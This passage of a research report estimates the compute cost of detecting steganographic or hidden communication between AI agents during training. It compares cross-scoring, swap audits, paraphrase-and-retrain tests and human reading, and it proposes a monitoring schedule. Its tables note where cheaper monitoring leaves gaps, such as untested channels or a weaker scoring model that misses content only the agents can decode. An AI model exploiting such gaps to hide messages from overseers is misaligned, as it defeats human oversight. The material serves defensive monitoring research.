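The outside reader in the table is the same size as the agents. If the agents have 7 billion parameters, a reader with 32 billion would need about 4.6 times as much compute as one their size. Measuring the steganographic gap also requires the worker's results with and without the message, but a full swap audit already includes both.

### Scoring every message under every input

Cross-scoring takes a lot of compute because it scores every message under every input. With 64 inputs and 8 messages each, that is $64^2\times 8=32{,}768$ scorings for 512 rollouts. Each scoring processes 1,200 tokens, so cross-scoring at every step would almost quintuple the run's compute.

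The simplest way to reduce computation is to process each input once, keep its key-value cache, and score all the messages against it. This reduces computation by a factor of six here, and by much more for long inputs. He and colleagues' test on company filings used 20 excerpts of 21,500 tokens each. Caching reduces the token passes needed to read the excerpts for all 8,000 scorings from 172 million to 430,000, not counting the summaries. It uses memory but loses no accuracy in principle.

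Training has already computed each message's score under its own input, but reusing those scores saves only 512 of the 32,768 score computations. Reuse can also introduce an error, because generation and training software can give slightly different log-probabilities for the same text. If a message's score under its own input comes from one program and its other scores come from another, the mismatch can be mistaken for information.

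Wang and colleagues' version reuses the rollouts and the model being trained, but it needs a log-likelihood for every pairing of text and prompt. With 8 prompts and 16 texts for each, that is 1,024 scores. Training itself needs only 128 of them, so the other 896 are extra computation, although Wang and colleagues write that their version requires "no additional model or inference pass". The appendix they cite for implementation details reports experiments on filtering, and their overhead figure of less than 0.1% of iteration time is for the variance of rewards, not for the scoring.

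Their step times are indirect evidence of the scoring cost. Without filtering, a step took about 90 seconds whether the 128 rollouts came from 8 prompts or from 128, although complete cross-scoring would need 16 times as many scores with 128 prompts. Either the timings left out the scoring, the system scored only a sample, or the scoring was very fast.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used a related calculation as a training reward for single models, which required computing it for every rollout. Each final output was scored under each of the 16 reasoning texts written for the same prompt. For $P$ prompts with $G$ texts each, this takes $PG^2$ scorings, or 4,096 for 64 prompts with 8 texts each. The equivalent for a team is to score the worker's action under each message the scout wrote for the same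 task. Like the original CIC, this gives zero if the scout's messages don't vary for a given task.

Cross-scoring takes much more compute when agents reason privately. Averaging over eight sampled trains of thought per input raises the number of scorings from 32,768 to 262,144, which take about as much compute as five training steps, even with caches.

### The price of precision

Zhang and Emu's audit in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* takes seven receiver runs per attempt, four of them with messages from other problems. With 100 problems and three seeds, it needs 2,100 receiver runs per checkpoint. In the example, the audit uses less compute than cached cross-scoring but takes 14 times as long, because the worker writes 1,800 tokens in every run.

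Narrow confidence intervals cost far more. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so

$$n_{\text{new}}=n_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{\text{old half-width}}{\text{new half-width}}\right)^2$$

For the 4B model on MATH-500, the interval for the content effect was about ±6 points with 60 problems. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 2,200 problems and 15,300 receiver runs. One such test would take as long as 21 training steps, and repeating it at 20 checkpoints would take 60% as long as the whole training run.

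By Zhang and Emu's standard, an effect is negligible if its interval lies within one point of zero. Even an interval of ±1 point would rarely meet that standard, because the estimate would have to be exactly zero. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 6,000 problems to have an 80% chance of meeting it.

Detecting a large loss is much cheaper. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of $\delta$ from a well-measured baseline, a test needs about

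$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

examples, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result for one example. In the four-room task, comparing one real message with one borrowed message gives a $\sigma$ of about 56 points. Detecting a fall in the content effect from 60 points to 30 takes about 27 examples, while detecting a fall to 54 takes about 680.

Borrowing four messages per problem makes sense when problems are scarce, but otherwise it is better to use more problems and borrow one message for each. If $K$ is the number of borrowed messages per problem and every run is equally noisy, the variance for a fixed number of runs is proportional to $(K+1)^2/K$. This expression equals 4 for one borrowed message and 6.25 for four, so borrowing four requires 56% more runs for the same precision.

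### Retraining and human reading

Paraphrase-and-retrain tests use the most compute because they train two new models. In the example, which assumes one pass over 10,000 worker transcripts (about 20 steps of the run's output), the test would use about 2.6% of the run's compute. With 2,000 test problems per model and accuracy around 80%, the difference between the models would be uncertain by about ±2.5 points. The 5-point difference that would have worried Roger should be detectable, but a 1.4-point difference would not. Chance variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

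A message and the scout's input together are about 900 words long. If reading them and recording a judgement takes five minutes, 100 messages take just over eight hours, and all 358,400 messages in the run would take one person about 15 working years. If 100 randomly chosen messages contain no fault, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty messages is still about 3%.

### More agents, longer messages and more turns

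A team of $A$ agents that can all write to each other has $A(A-1)$ directed channels, which is 2 for two agents, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. If a lead agent exchanges messages with 99 sub-agents that don't write to each other, there are only 198.

Message length matters most for cross-scoring, because caching avoids reprocessing the inputs but not the messages. If the messages grew from 200 tokens to 2,000, the number of token passes with caching would rise from 6.6 million to 65.6 million.

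In a conversation, each message follows all the earlier ones. Scoring $T$ messages separately, each with everything before it, takes

$$Tc+\frac{LT(T+1)}{2}$$

token passes. For 20 turns, that is 62,000. A cache that carries over from turn to turn brings it down to 5,000. Swaps are harder to economise on, because everything after the changed message has to run again. A swap at a randomly chosen turn means repeating about half the rollout on average.

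*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) measured the tokens and GPU time used to monitor agents step by step. The monitoring model used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, plus 2,300 to 3,400 to set up each trajectory. About 90% of the tokens were context that the model had to read. At those rates, monitoring a 50-step trajectory takes 182,000 to 238,000 tokens. In the main experiment, two local monitors used about 40 hours of consumer GPU time on 248 trajectories, or roughly five minutes per trajectory for each monitor.

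### What the savings give up

| Saving | Effect on cost | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-score 16 inputs with two messages each | 512 scorings instead of 32,768 | The ceiling falls from 6 bits to 4, and each reading is noisier |
| Use a 7B scoring model for 32B agents | 78% less per token | The score misses content that only the agents can decode |
| Reuse training rollouts in a swap test | No new runs with real messages | A changing mix of tasks can look like a change in messages |
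| Test 9 of 90 channels at each checkpoint | 90% less | A fault in one channel goes untested at nine checkpoints out of ten |
| Make the outside reader answer immediately | 1,000 tokens per run instead of 2,800 | A reader with time to think might have worked out the code |

Each extra bit of range in cross-scoring doubles the cost per message, so the ceiling limits how much extra spending can help. Noise is easier to reduce. For the 85% scout, 32 messages give a standard error of about 0.26 bits. Averaging over 20 steps reduces it to 0.06, but makes a sudden change slower to detect.

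Very small scoring models can also be unreliable, as He and colleagues found. A team of 3-billion-parameter agents might therefore need a scorer with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which uses more compute per token than the agents do.

Testing channels in rotation guarantees that each of the 90 is tested within ten checkpoints, whereas random sampling could miss one for much longer. Lowe and colleagues measured CIC without such shortcuts by trying every symbol in 1,000 test games. This took at most 10,000 message substitutions, which require little compute with such small networks.

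### A schedule for the example run

Scoring that takes little compute can run at every step, while tests that require agents to write can run only at selected checkpoints. The schedule below assumes 20 checkpoints, three alarms and one paraphrase-and-retrain test. Simple counts, such as message length and the share of agents that stay silent, add almost no compute.

| When | What to run | Share of the run's compute | Share of the run's time |
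|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Fluency and a frozen probe on all 512 messages; cross-scoring of 16 inputs with two messages each, by the sender and by a frozen copy | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Every 35 steps | Full swap audit on 100 fixed tasks with three attempts each; cross-scoring of 64 of those tasks by both models; frozen outside reader; retrained probe | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| After an alarm | Swap test on 2,000 tasks with one borrowed message each; human reading of 100 messages; paraphrase and retrain if the signs point to encoding | 3.1% | 4.1% |
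| Total | | 10.0% | 14.9% |

People would also spend about 25 hours reading. The checkpoint audits account for most of the time because they require 2,100 worker runs. They use saved copies of the models, so they can run on other machines without holding up training. All cross-scoring in the schedule uses cached inputs. The frozen reader's results without messages only have to be computed once, because neither the reader nor the tasks change.

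Published timings suggest that having a model read every rollout may take only a small share of a run's time. In a breakdown from *RollPacker* (2025), training with a language model as the judge spent 71% of its time on rollouts, 22% on training and 7% on computing the reward. Reward models that only score text take even less time, which *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls negligible. A monitor would still need a model other than the reward model to read the rollouts.

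Testing takes a smaller share of the compute as runs grow, because the number of examples a test needs depends on the precision required, not on the length of training. *Fast LLM Post-training* gives about 8,000 rollouts per step as typical for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that size, with rollouts as long as those in the example, the checkpoint tests would take about 0.2% of the compute instead of 3.6%. In a run with only 64 completions per step, as in Bakker and Anwar's experiments, they would take about 29%. Bakker and Anwar's own check was much smaller. Qwen3-32B read 800 rollouts in each evaluation, less than 2% of the number the run generated for training.
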